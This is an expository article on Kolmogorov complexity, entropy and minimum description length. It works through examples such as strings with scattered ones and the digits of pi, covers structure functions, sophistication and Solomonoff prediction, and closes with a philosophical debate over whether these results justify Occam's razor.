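# Kolmogorov complexity, compression and the search for simple models in data

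## Description length, programs and entropy

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object, such as a text, an image or a table of measurements. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then halts. A person can dictate a thousand repetitions of the same digit in a few words because the digits follow a pattern, but has to read out a thousand coin tosses one at a time. One way to find patterns in data is therefore to look for a short description of it, since whatever makes the description short is a regularity in the data. A good deal of statistics and machine learning uses some version of this idea, usually with a cruder measure of length than program length.

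Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the definition separately in the 1960s. Solomonoff came first and wanted a theory of prediction. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) assigned probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print them. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Kolmogorov came to the idea later, from information theory and the problem of randomness, and Chaitin was the third inventor. Kolmogorov's 1965 paper appeared in English as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968).

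### Strings and programs

A string is a finite row of symbols, and for this theory two symbols, 0 and 1, are enough. Each 0 or 1 is a bit. Shen (2014) uses the alphabet as an example in *Algorithmic information theory*. Five bits have 2^5 = 32 combinations, enough to give each of the 26 letters its own, while four bits have only 16. A page of 2,000 letters therefore becomes a 10,000-bit string. Pictures, sounds and measurements turn into strings in much the same way.

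Encoding text at five bits per letter ignores any pattern in it. A program can use patterns to give a shorter description. A string of 10,000 ones takes 10,000 bits to write out, but *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a one-line program for it, a loop that counts from 1 to 10,000 and prints a 1 each time. Only the number 10,000 in that line depends on the length of the string, and a number n takes about log2 n bits in binary, here 14. For ten million ones, the number takes 24 bits and the rest of the line is unchanged.

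To make "program" exact, the theory uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, which reads a string of bits as its input and then either prints something and halts or runs for ever. Some Turing machines are universal: if the input consists of a description of another machine followed by that machine's own input, a universal machine produces whatever the other machine would have produced. Java, LISP and nearly every other programming language are universal in this sense, provided one pretends that memory never runs out. Fix one universal machine U. Then

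K(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U prints x and halts.

This definition has two versions. Plain complexity allows any string of bits as a program, while prefix complexity allows only programs that mark their own end. The two differ by at most a logarithmic term, and K here means prefix complexity.

Kolmogorov complexity considers only descriptions that are programs. This excludes no usable description, because a description is useful only if someone can recover the object from it, and on the usual view in mathematics and logic, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could follow mechanically. Every string x has at least one program, because a program can simply quote x. This takes a few extra bits to mark where the quotation ends, so K(x) is never much larger than the length of x. The length of any other program that prints x is also an upper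 bound on K(x). In practice, people work with upper bounds because no algorithm computes K(x) for every x.

### Changing the language

The choice of U looks arbitrary, and a string might have a short program in one language and a long one in another. The invariance theorem limits how far this can go. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that, for every string x of every length,

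|K1(x) − K2(x)| ≤ C.

To prove this, let p be the shortest Java program that prints x, and take a LISP program that translates Java into LISP and runs the result. That translator followed by p is a description of x in LISP, so K in LISP is at most K in Java plus the length of the translator. A translator from LISP to Java gives the same bound with the languages swapped. Neither translator depends on x, and C is the length of the longer one.

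C may be large. If the translator takes a million bits, the complexity of the same string can differ by a million bits between two languages. That is 0.1% of the length of a billion-bit string, but a thousand times the length of a thousand-bit string. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore accept that the theory is about growth. They consider it meaningful to claim that K increases with the logarithm of a string's length, but not very meaningful to claim that one particular string has a complexity of 37. This dependence on language is also the basis of an objection to treating short descriptions as more credible than long ones.

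### Most strings have no pattern to find

There are 2^n strings of n bits. Counting the empty string, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1 binary descriptions shorter than n − c bits. Each description stands for at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^c of the n-bit strings can have a description that short.

The share of strings that can be compressed falls very fast as the required saving grows. Nannen (2003) calculates in *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* that fewer than 0.1% of strings can have a description that saves more than ten bits. For twenty bits, the share is less than one in a million. These limits hold for strings of any length, so even among billion-bit strings, only a tiny minority can be shortened by three bytes or more. A better programming language does not help, because the argument uses only the fact that one description cannot stand for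 two strings. The same limits therefore apply to every file compressor.

A fair coin gives every string of n tosses the same probability, so a long run of tosses will almost certainly have a complexity close to its own length. The theory calls a single string x random if no program much shorter than x prints it. Nearly all possible data are random in this sense and have no simple model. Because compressible strings are so rare, compression is evidence that data did not come from a fair coin. If a code is fixed in advance, the probability that a fair coin produces a string which the code shortens by more than c bits is below 1 in 2^c. Data that shrink by a hundred bits under such a code almost certainly did not come from a fair coin.

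### Probability as code length

Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from 1948, also measures information in bits of description, but it starts from a source of messages rather than a single object. A sender and a receiver both know how probable each message is, and they want to use as few bits as possible on average. They do this by giving short code words to probable messages and long ones to improbable messages.

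Suppose a source emits the letters a, b, c and d with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and we encode them as 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream 0111100 into a, d, b, a without separators. The average code word length is 1.75 bits per letter, while a code with equal-length words would need 2. In this code, a letter of probability p has a word of exactly −log2 p bits. More generally, for any probabilities p(x) there is a code that gives x a word of −log2 p(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number.

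If no code word is the beginning of another, the word lengths l must satisfy Kraft's inequality, which requires the sum of 2^(−l) over all the words to be at most 1. A one-bit word takes up half of this total and a two-bit word a quarter, so a short word for one message means longer words for others, just as a high probability for one outcome leaves less for the rest. Choosing a code therefore amounts to choosing a set of probabilities, and vice versa. A code based on the wrong probabilities uses more bits than necessary. If the four letters are equally frequent, for example, the code above averages 2.25 bits per letter where 2 would be enough. Nannen and others call the excess of 0.25 bits the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the assumed ones.

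Entropy is the average ideal code length:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

Shannon proved that the best code of this type has an average length between H(X) and H(X) + 1 bits. The extra bit hardly matters for long messages. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, a coin that comes up heads one time in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin that always lands the same way has zero.

Entropy also gives a measure of what two variables have in common. To describe X and Y separately costs H(X) + H(Y) bits on average. To describe them together costs H(X,Y), the entropy of the pair. The saving is the mutual information,

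I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

If two fair coins are rigged to agree nine times in ten, describing them separately takes two bits per round. Describing them together takes one bit for the first coin and an average of 0.469 bits for whether the second agrees. The difference, 0.531 bits, is their mutual information. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the variables are independent. It is also symmetric, meaning that a variable X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X.

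### How the two theories meet

Shannon entropy is a property of a source, while Kolmogorov complexity is a property of an individual object, and the two can differ greatly. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2010) consider a source that sends only two possible messages. Its entropy is at most one bit, even if each message is an enormous string with no pattern. They also consider a string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones. If the source produces all strings of that length with equal probability, Shannon's code uses nearly ten quadrillion bits for this string, as for every other, although about 55 bits are enough to describe it by giving its length in binary and the digit to repeat. They quote Kolmogorov, who thought the probabilistic definition well suited to a stream of congratulatory telegrams but did not see how to apply it to a novel, or to the translation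 of a novel relative to the original.

On average, however, the two quantities nearly coincide. Call a source P computable if some program calculates the probability P(x) of any string x to whatever precision one asks for, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest such program. Then

0 ≤ (average of K(x) under P) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + a constant,

where the constant depends only on the universal machine. The lower bound holds because shortest programs are themselves a code in which no word is the beginning of another, and no such code can have an average length below the entropy. For the upper bound, it is enough to exhibit one program for x that is short enough. Let it consist of a description of P, which takes K(P) bits, followed by the code word for x in Shannon's code for P, which takes about −log2 P(x) bits. A machine that has P can rebuild the code and look the word up. Averaging over x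 turns −log2 P(x) into the entropy.

For n tosses of a coin with a simple bias, K(P) grows only with the logarithm of n while the entropy grows with n, so the gap per toss goes to zero. Grünwald and Vitányi find this remarkable, with some reason, since a single code made of shortest programs is nearly optimal for all computable sources, whereas Shannon's code has to change with each source. The K(P) term matters when the source is complicated. If P puts all its probability on a single patternless string, the entropy is zero but K of the string is about the string's length. K(P) accounts for the difference, because no short program computes P.

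Mutual information has a counterpart for individual strings, K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. If x and y are drawn from a computable joint distribution P, the average of this quantity is likewise close to Shannon's I(X;Y), to within about 2K(P) bits. This definition at least gives a meaning to the question about the novel and its translation.

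### A hundred ones, and a million digits of π

A string of 1,000 bits with exactly 100 ones, scattered in no particular order, can be described by two numbers. The first is the count of ones, which can be anything from 0 to 1,000 and so takes log2 1,001, or about 10 bits. The second gives their positions. There are about 6.4 × 10^139 ways to place 100 ones among 1,000 positions, and if sender and receiver agree on an order for listing them all, the sender can identify the right arrangement by its place in the list, which takes about 464 bits. The total is about 474 bits instead of 1,000, plus a fixed program that rebuilds the string from the two numbers. Shannon's code for a coin that lands on one with probability 1/10 needs nearly the same number of bits, about 469, with 3.32 for each of the 100 ones and 0.152 for each of the 900 zeros.

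Most such strings cannot be compressed much further. The counting argument also applies within the list, so fewer than one in 2^c of the strings with 100 ones has a description shorter than 464 − c bits. Exceptions include the string with a one in every tenth position, which a short loop can print.

The binary digits of π are an exception on a much larger scale. In *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators for Cryptographic Applications* (2010), NIST, the US standards institute, applied its tests to a million of them. Each test gives a P-value, the probability that a truly random source would produce a result at least as uneven. The comparison of zeros with ones gave 0.578, and the count of runs of identical digits gave 0.419. All sixteen values in the published list are above 0.01, the suite's default threshold for rejecting randomness. The lowest, from a test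 for periodic patterns, is just above it at 0.0102, but one value that low is not very surprising among sixteen tests.

Far longer stretches of π look just as random. In *Can π generate itself?*, Razeto and Rossi (2026) used the 314 trillion decimal digits of a record computation as random numbers. They cut the digits into short blocks, read each block as the two coordinates of a point in a square, and counted the points that fell inside a quarter circle. A truly random point falls inside it with probability π/4. From 22.4 trillion points they recovered π as 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035, which is about as close as real random numbers would have come. As of August 2026 nobody had proved that π is normal, meaning that every block of digits occurs in it as often as chance would predict.

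A million binary digits of π therefore carry about one bit each by symbol counts, and a code based on those counts saves almost nothing. But K of the string is small, because one fixed program can print the first n digits for any n given as input. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, supplying n takes at most log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n + 1 bits, which is about 30 bits for a million digits. NIST generated its digits with a few lines of Mathematica. The program is that short partly because Mathematica has a built-in routine for π, which a program in a more basic language would have to include. But the routine adds the same number of bits whether the program prints a million digits or 314 trillion.

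This is consistent with the theorem about averages. The average complexity of a million fair tosses is close to a million bits, and the digits of π are one of the very rare strings whose complexity is far lower. A string can pass every statistical check in common use and still have a pattern that accounts for all of it. Someone who had only the digits of π and a table of frequencies would take them for noise.

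## How a short description yields a model

K(x) measures how much information a string contains, but it is highest for pure noise. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans use television pictures to illustrate this problem in *The problem of Sophistication*. A simple recurring pattern has a very short description, while white noise, in which every pixel is black or white at random, has the longest. Noise with more black pixels than white falls in between, and so does a film with landscapes, faces and plot twists. The darker noise and the film can therefore have the same complexity, although the film has a great deal of structure and the noise has almost none.

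K(x) alone doesn't show how much of a string is pattern, or what the pattern is. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* (2006) uses the example of a series of astronomical observations. A short description of them consists of the laws of gravity with the right parameters, followed by the measurement errors. An astronomer wants only the laws, but K(x) is the combined length of both parts.

### Two-part codes

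A two-part code separates them. It first states a model and then states the data with the model's help. In Kolmogorov's version, a model of a string x is a finite set S of strings, one of which is x. The description consists of a program that lists S, which takes K(S) bits, and the position of x in the list, which takes log2 |S| bits if S has |S| members. Since this is one way of describing x,

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log2 |S| + a constant.

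The earlier 474-bit description of a string with 100 ones was a two-part code. Its model was the set of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones. The first part used about 10 bits to state the number of ones, and the second used 464 to give the string's position in a list of that set.

Statisticians usually use probability distributions as models. As a model, a set is equivalent to a distribution that gives all its members equal probability. For other distributions P, the ideal code length −log2 P(x) replaces log2 |S|. According to *Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions* (Vitányi, 2003), switching from sets to computable distributions changes the results by at most a logarithmic term.

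Some models are useless. The set of all n-bit strings is very easy to describe, but it captures only the length of x, so it underfits. The set {x} has a complexity of about K(x) and overfits, because it includes every accident in the data as part of the pattern.

A good model S of x meets two conditions. One is that x is a typical member of S, which means that no program given S can identify x using far fewer bits than x's position in a list of S's members takes. K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given S as input, and the randomness deficiency of x in S is log2 |S| − K(x|S). A string of 1,000 zeros has a deficiency of nearly 1,000 bits in the set of all 1,000-bit strings, because the short description "all zeros" identifies it. In any set, at most one member in 2^c has a deficiency above c bits.

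A model for which the data are typical need not be the true one. Vitányi argues that if a fair coin happens to land heads every time, a good method should conclude that the coin is heavily biased. That conclusion is false, but the data contain no evidence against it.

The other condition is that the whole description should be about as short as possible, so that K(S) + log2 |S| is close to K(x). A set can fail this condition even when x is a typical member. For example, x is typical of the set {x, y}, where y is an unrelated string without a pattern, but describing the set requires describing all of y. A set that meets both conditions is called a sufficient statistic. The term comes from classical statistics, where it means a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the model, as the number of heads does for a coin of unknown bias. The simplest such set is the minimal sufficient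 statistic. Its program contains the pattern in x, and the position of x in the list contains the noise.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov put this trade-off into a single curve at a conference in Tallinn, in 1973 or 1974 (accounts differ). The structure function of x is

h_x(k) = the smallest value of log2 |S| among all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

Here k is a limit on the complexity of the model, and h_x(k) is the number of bits needed to identify the data within the smallest permitted set. The curve falls as k increases and reaches zero at about K(x), when k is large enough to describe {x}. It cannot go much below the line k + h_x(k) = K(x), since no two-part description is much shorter than K(x). Wherever the curve touches this line, the corresponding set is a sufficient statistic, and the minimal one is at the leftmost point of contact.

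After that point, the curve follows the line down. If we cut the list of members in half and state in the model which half contains x, the model becomes about one bit longer and the position of x takes one bit less to state. Repeating this moves the noise into the model bit by bit without shortening the total description.

For 1,000 coin tosses, the curve starts at 1,000 bits, where k is just large enough to describe the string's length. It is already on the line at that point, and it falls by one bit for each extra bit of model. The minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all 1,000-bit strings, so the string has no pattern beyond its length. Kolmogorov called strings with such a curve "probabilistically random".

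For a million binary digits of π, the curve stays high until k is large enough for a program that computes π and the number of digits to print. It then drops to zero, because the program determines the whole string and leaves no noise.

*Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) gives the simple mixed case of a patternless string followed by an equal number of zeros. With 500 bits in each half, the curve begins at 1,000. It drops to 500 once k bits are enough to state that the second half is all zeros, then falls by one bit for each further bit of model. The curve for the string with 100 scattered ones is similar, with a drop from 1,000 to 464 that takes about 10 bits of model. A pattern appears in the curve as a steep drop, where a few more bits of model save many bits of data.

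Vitányi reports two general results about these curves. First, at every limit k, the smallest permitted set is also one in which x is as typical as any model of that complexity allows, up to a logarithmic error. This is useful because a search can shorten a two-part description step by step, but no algorithm can approach the most typical model directly. Second, every curve shape consistent with the constraints above is the curve of some string.

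Some strings therefore have a curve that stays high until k is close to K(x), and their simplest good model is as complex as the string itself. A string drawn at random from a distribution P has a randomness deficiency of more than c bits under P with a probability of at most 1 in 2^c. A simple random process is thus almost always a good model for the strings it produces, so it rarely produces one of these exceptions. Vereshchagin and Shen regard it as a philosophical question whether such strings occur in the real world. Mathematicians can prove that they exist but, according to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), cannot identify a specific one.

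### Sophistication, logical depth and effective complexity

Moshe Koppel and Henri Atlan coined the term "sophistication" for the length of the model part of x's two-part description. When the model is a set S, sophistication is the smallest K(S) for which the two-part description is within some fixed number of bits c of K(x). Charles Bennett's logical depth is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to print x, so both coin tosses and simple repetitions are shallow. Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's effective complexity is the length of a compressed description of an object's regularities, and people have some freedom to decide which regularities count.

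Sophistication and depth are closely related. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) defines a version of sophistication that does not need the constant c and agrees with a form of depth to within a logarithmic term. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the number of steps needed to compute a highly sophisticated string from its shortest description grows faster than any computable function of its sophistication. But the intricate patterns that can form when two fluids mix add little to the sophistication of the result, because a program with unlimited time can reproduce them from the laws of motion and a suitable random starting state.

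### Whether the split depends on the language

Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant. Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, argue that sophistication has no such bound and may be impossible to quantify objectively. One reason is that sophistication uses the simplest model whose total description length is within c bits of K(x). If a new language makes that model a few bits longer, it can fall outside this cut-off, and the simplest remaining model may be thousands of bits more complex.

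*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* gives an example of such a jump, using a string x for which the set of all strings of the same length yields a total description δ bits longer than the shortest. Only {x} qualifies if c is below δ, so the sophistication is K(x), but it drops close to zero once c is slightly above δ. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed coarse sophistication as a remedy. According to *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023), coarse sophistication is more stable because it adds c to the measure as a penalty instead of fixing it in advance.

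A harder problem is that one very general model can fit almost everything. Suppose someone writes out a patternless block of 10,000 bits 100 times and then flips one bit in ten at random. The natural description of the resulting million bits uses 10,000 bits for the block and about 469,000 for the flips. Most people would call the block the pattern and the flips the noise. But a universal computer is also a model, and its description has the same fixed length for every string. If the data part is the shortest program for a string x, the total length is within a constant of K(x). The block is then in the data part, so it counts as noise along with the flips.

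Most definitions try to exclude universal computers as models by allowing only models that halt on every input. Bloem and colleagues get round this restriction with a universal computer that always halts, because it stops after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function. That function grows so fast that the limit hardly ever matters, and the computer's shortest description of x is within a constant of K(x) for all but the most exotic strings. In some description languages, this computer is the selected model for all ordinary data. In others, the model {x} gives a shorter description than every other model by as many bits as one likes, so even a sequence of coin tosses is classed entirely as structure.

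Coarse sophistication does not solve this problem, since the time-limited universal computer is a small model with a small penalty. The block counts as the model only if someone rules out the universal computer in advance. Sophistication is also difficult to approximate in practice. One approximates K(x) by searching for a short program. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) notes that approximating sophistication requires searching simultaneously over possible models and over ways to specify x using each model.

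### Minimum description length

Minimum description length, or MDL, starts from a stated class of models. Jorma Rissanen introduced the name and the method in 1978, in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. As Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, recount, that paper used a two-part code for models with adjustable parameters. The rule is to choose the model M that minimises

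L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, including its parameters, and L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to state the data D with the model's help. If M is a probability distribution, L(D|M) is −log2 of the probability that M gives to D. Both quantities are computable once one has fixed the codes, although finding the best model in a large class can take a great deal of computing. A class of biased coins or Markov chains also contains no universal computer that could absorb every pattern. The price is that MDL can only find patterns that some model in the class can express, and it can go wrong when every model in the class is false.

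A real-valued parameter can have infinitely many digits, but L(M) only needs to cover the precision to which the data determine it. For 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands on one with probability 0.1, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.0095. Stating a value that is off by one standard error makes the data part only about 0.7 bits longer, so adding finer detail saves little. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses. A grid with that spacing has about √n values between 0 and 1, and picking one of them takes log2 √n bits, which is half of log2 n. For 1,000 tosses, that is about 5 bits.

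With k parameters, the total becomes

(code length of D under the best-fitting parameters) + (k/2) log2 n + C,

where C does not grow with n. Grünwald and Roos give this as the common behaviour of the main MDL codes, provided that the models are regular enough and the best-fitting parameters stay away from the edges of their range. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a standard score for comparing statistical models. It consists of the same formula without C, usually in natural logarithms and multiplied by two, so for large samples the two methods mostly choose the same model. They can differ on small samples, because C depends on how flexible a model is and not just on how many parameters it has.

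### Three models of a thousand bits

For the 1,000-bit string with 100 scattered ones, a fair-coin model has no parameters and needs 1,000 bits for the data. A biased-coin model needs 5 bits for its parameter and 469 for the data. A slightly richer model is a Markov chain in which the probability of a one depends on the previous two bits. It has four parameters, one for each possible pair of previous bits (00, 01, 10 and 11), which take 20 bits at 5 bits each.

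The Markov model always fits at least as well as the biased coin, because it can set all four probabilities to the same value. On data with no further pattern, each extra parameter shortens the encoded data by about 0.7 bits on average by fitting noise. Three extra parameters therefore save about 2 bits but take 15 bits to describe. The table compares this string with a string that has a 1 in every tenth position.

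| Model | Parameters | Data, scattered ones | Total | Data, every tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased coin | 5 | 469 | 474 | 469 | 474 |
| Markov chain | 20 | 467 | 487 | 435 | 455 |

The figure of 20 bits somewhat overstates what is needed to describe the Markov chain's parameters. In the scattered string the pair 11 occurs only about ten times, so the data determine its parameter too poorly to justify stating it precisely. Allotting each parameter half the logarithm of the number of times its pair occurs reduces the 20 bits to about 13 and the total to about 480, but the biased coin still gives the shorter description.

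When a one appears in every tenth position, the Markov chain does better. A one follows the pair 00 one time in eight and never follows any other pair, which saves 34 bits on the data. But the total is still 455 bits, which is very long for such a simple string. A model with a separate probability for each place in a ten-step cycle would need about 50 bits for its ten parameters and almost none for the data, but MDL can choose it only if someone has included it in the class.

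The table leaves out the bits needed to name the model. Naming one of three models takes under 2 bits, but the number matters when there are millions of candidates, for example when a model may use any subset of a thousand variables. Counting these bits then favours models with few variables.

### Normalised maximum likelihood

Stating a rounded parameter wastes bits because it gives the same data several descriptions, one for each nearby value of the parameter. Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) avoids this by describing the data in one part. It assigns each possible data set the probability it has under the parameters that fit it best. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because the parameters are fitted separately to each data set. Dividing each probability by their sum gives a proper probability distribution, and therefore a code.

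Two coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, show how this works. A coin that always lands on 0 gives 00 a probability of 1, and a coin that always lands on 1 gives 11 a probability of 1. A fair coin fits 01 and 10 best, giving each a probability of 1/4. These four probabilities sum to 2.5, and dividing each by that sum gives NML probabilities of 0.4 for 00 and 11 and 0.1 for 01 and 10. The NML code for each string is therefore log2 2.5, or about 1.32, bits longer than the code based on the coin that fits that string best.

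This extra length, the logarithm of the sum, measures the complexity of the model class. It is zero for a class with a single distribution and grows as the class fits more data sets well. If a class has, for every n-bit string, a distribution that gives that string a probability of 1, the sum is 2^n, so the extra length is n bits and the class compresses nothing. Choosing models by best fit alone would always favour such a class. For biased coins and 1,000 tosses, the sum is about 40.3 and the extra length is 5.3 bits, close to the 5 bits from the rule of thumb.

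No other code has a smaller worst-case extra length, whether or not any model in the class is true. However, the sum is infinite for many common models of unbounded data, including a normal distribution with an unknown mean. Grünwald and Roos therefore weight the parameter values with a function they call a luckiness function. It resembles a Bayesian prior, but a large weight expresses a hope of good predictions from small samples, not a belief that the parameters are true.

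### Prequential codes

A prequential code predicts each data point from the earlier ones and encodes the actual outcome in −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the prediction gave that outcome. The total code length is the sum of these bits over all the data points. The receiver can decode the data without being told the parameters, because at each step the sender and receiver can compute the same prediction from the data so far.

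For a biased coin, a common prediction for the next bit after m bits with m1 ones is

probability of a one = (m1 + 1/2) / (m + 1).

The first prediction gives a one probability 1/2, so the first bit takes 1 bit to encode. If it is a zero, the predicted probability of a one falls to 1/4, and another zero takes 0.42 bits. After two zeros the probability is 1/6, and a third zero takes 0.26 bits. The halves added to the counts keep this probability above zero. If the code used the plain frequency instead, a one would have probability zero after a run of only zeros, and encoding it would take infinitely many bits.

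Over the whole string with 100 ones, these code lengths add up to 474.3 bits, whatever the order of the ones and zeros. NML also gives 474.3 bits, and the count-and-position code from earlier gives 474.4. That code uses 10 bits for the number of ones instead of 5, but knowing the exact count shortens the rest of the description by about as much. This agreement suggests that the total depends more on the model class and the data than on the particular code.

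Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid both developed the prequential approach in 1984. Under this approach, MDL selects the model that is best overall at predicting each data point from the earlier ones, because that model gives the shortest code. Grünwald and Roos compare it to cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, but a prequential code always predicts later data from earlier data. The approach also works for any method that outputs probabilities, including neural networks, for which it is hard to determine a code length for each parameter.

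### Curves of loss against complexity

Two recent papers replace the uncomputable parts of the ideal definitions. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (Kolpakov, 2026; first posted in 2025) keeps the form of Kolmogorov's structure function, but replaces K(S) with a complexity measure that the user chooses and log2 |S| with the model's error on its training data. The curve then gives the lowest training error at each level of complexity. To trace it, Kolpakov minimises error + λ × complexity for many values of λ. As λ falls, the minimum moves to more complex models, and each switch from one model to another produces a kink.

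Kolpakov treats this penalised search as equivalent to the original curve, which is correct only if the curve is convex. On a convex curve, each further unit of complexity reduces the error by no more than the one before. If the curve is not convex, it can contain models that no value of λ selects.

The experiments fit noisy sine waves. When the model is a sum of sine and cosine waves, the error falls sharply once the model includes the frequency that generated the data, as expected. Decision trees, which split the range of inputs into ever smaller intervals, are more informative because they can overfit. When the noise is strong, their error on new data falls as the trees get deeper, then rises beyond a certain depth.

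Kolpakov also compared three measures of complexity on the same set of trees. The tree with the lowest error on noise-free test data was different along each of the three curves. It had a depth of 8 and an error of 1.21 when the measure was tree depth, a depth of 6 and an error of 0.80 when it was the size of the tree's compressed file, and a depth of 11 and an error of 1.24 when it was the entropy of how the data spread over the final branches. This was a single run on a toy problem, so it does not establish that compressed size is the best measure, but it does show that the choice of language can change the model. Kolpakov accepts that the best trade-off depends on what the user decides to measure.

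### Structure that appears only in the whole

Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, use two-part codes to ask when a whole has structure that its parts lack. Let x consist of two parts, a and b, and let m_x, m_a and m_b be the simplest models that give the shortest two-part descriptions of x, a and b. The new structure in the whole is

K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

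the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole for someone who already has the models of the parts.

Computer programs illustrate this, with a library of reusable functions as the model. Suppose two programs each contain the same long calculation once. Turning the calculation into a function doesn't shorten either program alone, but it does shorten the two together, so the best library for the pair has a new entry. If both programs already use the same library, joining them adds nothing to it. If they are unrelated, the joint library is just their two libraries side by side. In both cases the measure is close to zero. Mutual information, by contrast, is also positive when the programs only share a library that each already has.

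The objection about universal computers applies to the ideal version. If the class of models includes the time-limited universal computer, the same small model can serve for the whole and for both parts, and the measure is close to zero for almost every object. In practice, the results therefore depend largely on the choice of a narrower class. For strings, Elmoznino and colleagues use grammars, lists of named replacement rules such as "A stands for 01" and "B stands for AA". They repeatedly split each string into halves and measure how much new grammar appears at each join.

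They then used the measure as the target of an evolutionary search over strings of 128 symbols from an alphabet of eight. Starting from 10,000 random strings, the search ran for 2,000 generations and favoured strings with new structure at every scale. For comparison, a second search favoured strings with the largest total model. Across ten runs, the strings selected for compositional structure had grammars that were more deeply nested but had fewer and shorter rules. This shows that the measure picks out something other than the amount of structure. The result is weaker evidence that the measure captures compositionality in general, because the grammars used to assess the strings came from an algorithm closely related to the one in the search target.

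For images of 64 by 64 pixels, Elmoznino and colleagues used small neural networks instead of grammars. The images selected for compositional structure had repeated motifs and consistent colours, while those selected for total structure often consisted of unrelated bands of colour. The experiment had only three runs, and the researchers concede that it is hard to judge by eye whether an image contains a hierarchy. The scores also depend on how an object is divided into parts, which they leave as an open problem. They have not yet tested whether the scores change with a different compressor.

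## Whether the shortest description deserves belief

MDL selects the model that gives the shortest total description, but this does not settle whether that model is likely to be true, or even to predict well. Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Measuring simplicity in bits allows researchers to prove theorems about this advice, and much of the debate is about what those theorems establish.

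### Solomonoff's prior

A Bayesian starts with a probability for every hypothesis, called a prior, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The rules of probability fix the updating but leave the prior open. Solomonoff proposed to base it on program length. Feed random bits to a universal computer, and let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. A given program of length L turns up with probability 2^(−L), so

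M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

counting each program only up to the point where it has printed x. The predicted probability that a one comes next is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a one added. Up to a constant factor, M is also a weighted average over all computable sources of data (and some that a computer can only approximate), in which a source μ has the weight 2^(−K(μ)).

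In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this predictor learns. Suppose a computable source μ produces the data, and compare M's probability of a one with the true probability at each step. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the bound as

expected total of (M's probability − true probability)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

If μ takes 1,000 bits to describe, the right-hand side is about 693, ignoring the constant. Because the total covers every step of an infinite sequence, M's probability is off by more than 0.1 at no more than 69,300 steps on average.

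The proof compares code lengths. Because the average M includes the true source μ, M gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. A prequential code based on M is therefore at most K(μ) bits longer than one based on μ. Each inaccurate prediction adds to this excess on average, so the limit on the excess also limits the total error.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues that Solomonoff's prior is essentially the best available. Any other prior that a short program can compute improves the bound by at most a constant. Hutter also considers an example in which all proportions of black ravens are equally probable in advance. After 1,000 ravens, all black, the probability that the next million will all be black is only about 0.1%. The hypothesis that every raven is black still has a probability of zero, however many black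 ravens are observed. Assigning half the prior probability to that hypothesis raises the 0.1% to 99.9%. Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every proportion that a program can compute, including 100%, so evidence can confirm a general law.

The bound requires the true source to be computable, but the observations need not be independent and the conditions can change. Hutter considers computability a mild assumption, since no one has found a physical system that a computer could not in principle simulate. But the bound grows with K(μ), the length of the shortest description of the source, so the guarantee is strong only when the source is simple. If describing the source takes a billion bits, the bound allows poor predictions for a very long time.

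### The charge of circularity

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), argues that it is circular to use the theorem to justify Occam's razor. The argument he criticises is that M favours continuations that keep the data compressible, and M is reliable in nearly every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg's argument uses a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. A source is "effective" if a program can approximate its probabilities from below. The predictors M for all universal computers are exactly the Bayesian averages that give some weight to every effective source, with weights that a program can also approximate from below. Any Bayesian average over a countable list of sources learns whichever source on the list produced the data, and its total error is at most proportional to −log2 of that source's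 weight. This holds for lists that have nothing to do with simplicity. The theorem about M establishes that a method which assumes an effective source is reliable if the source is effective.

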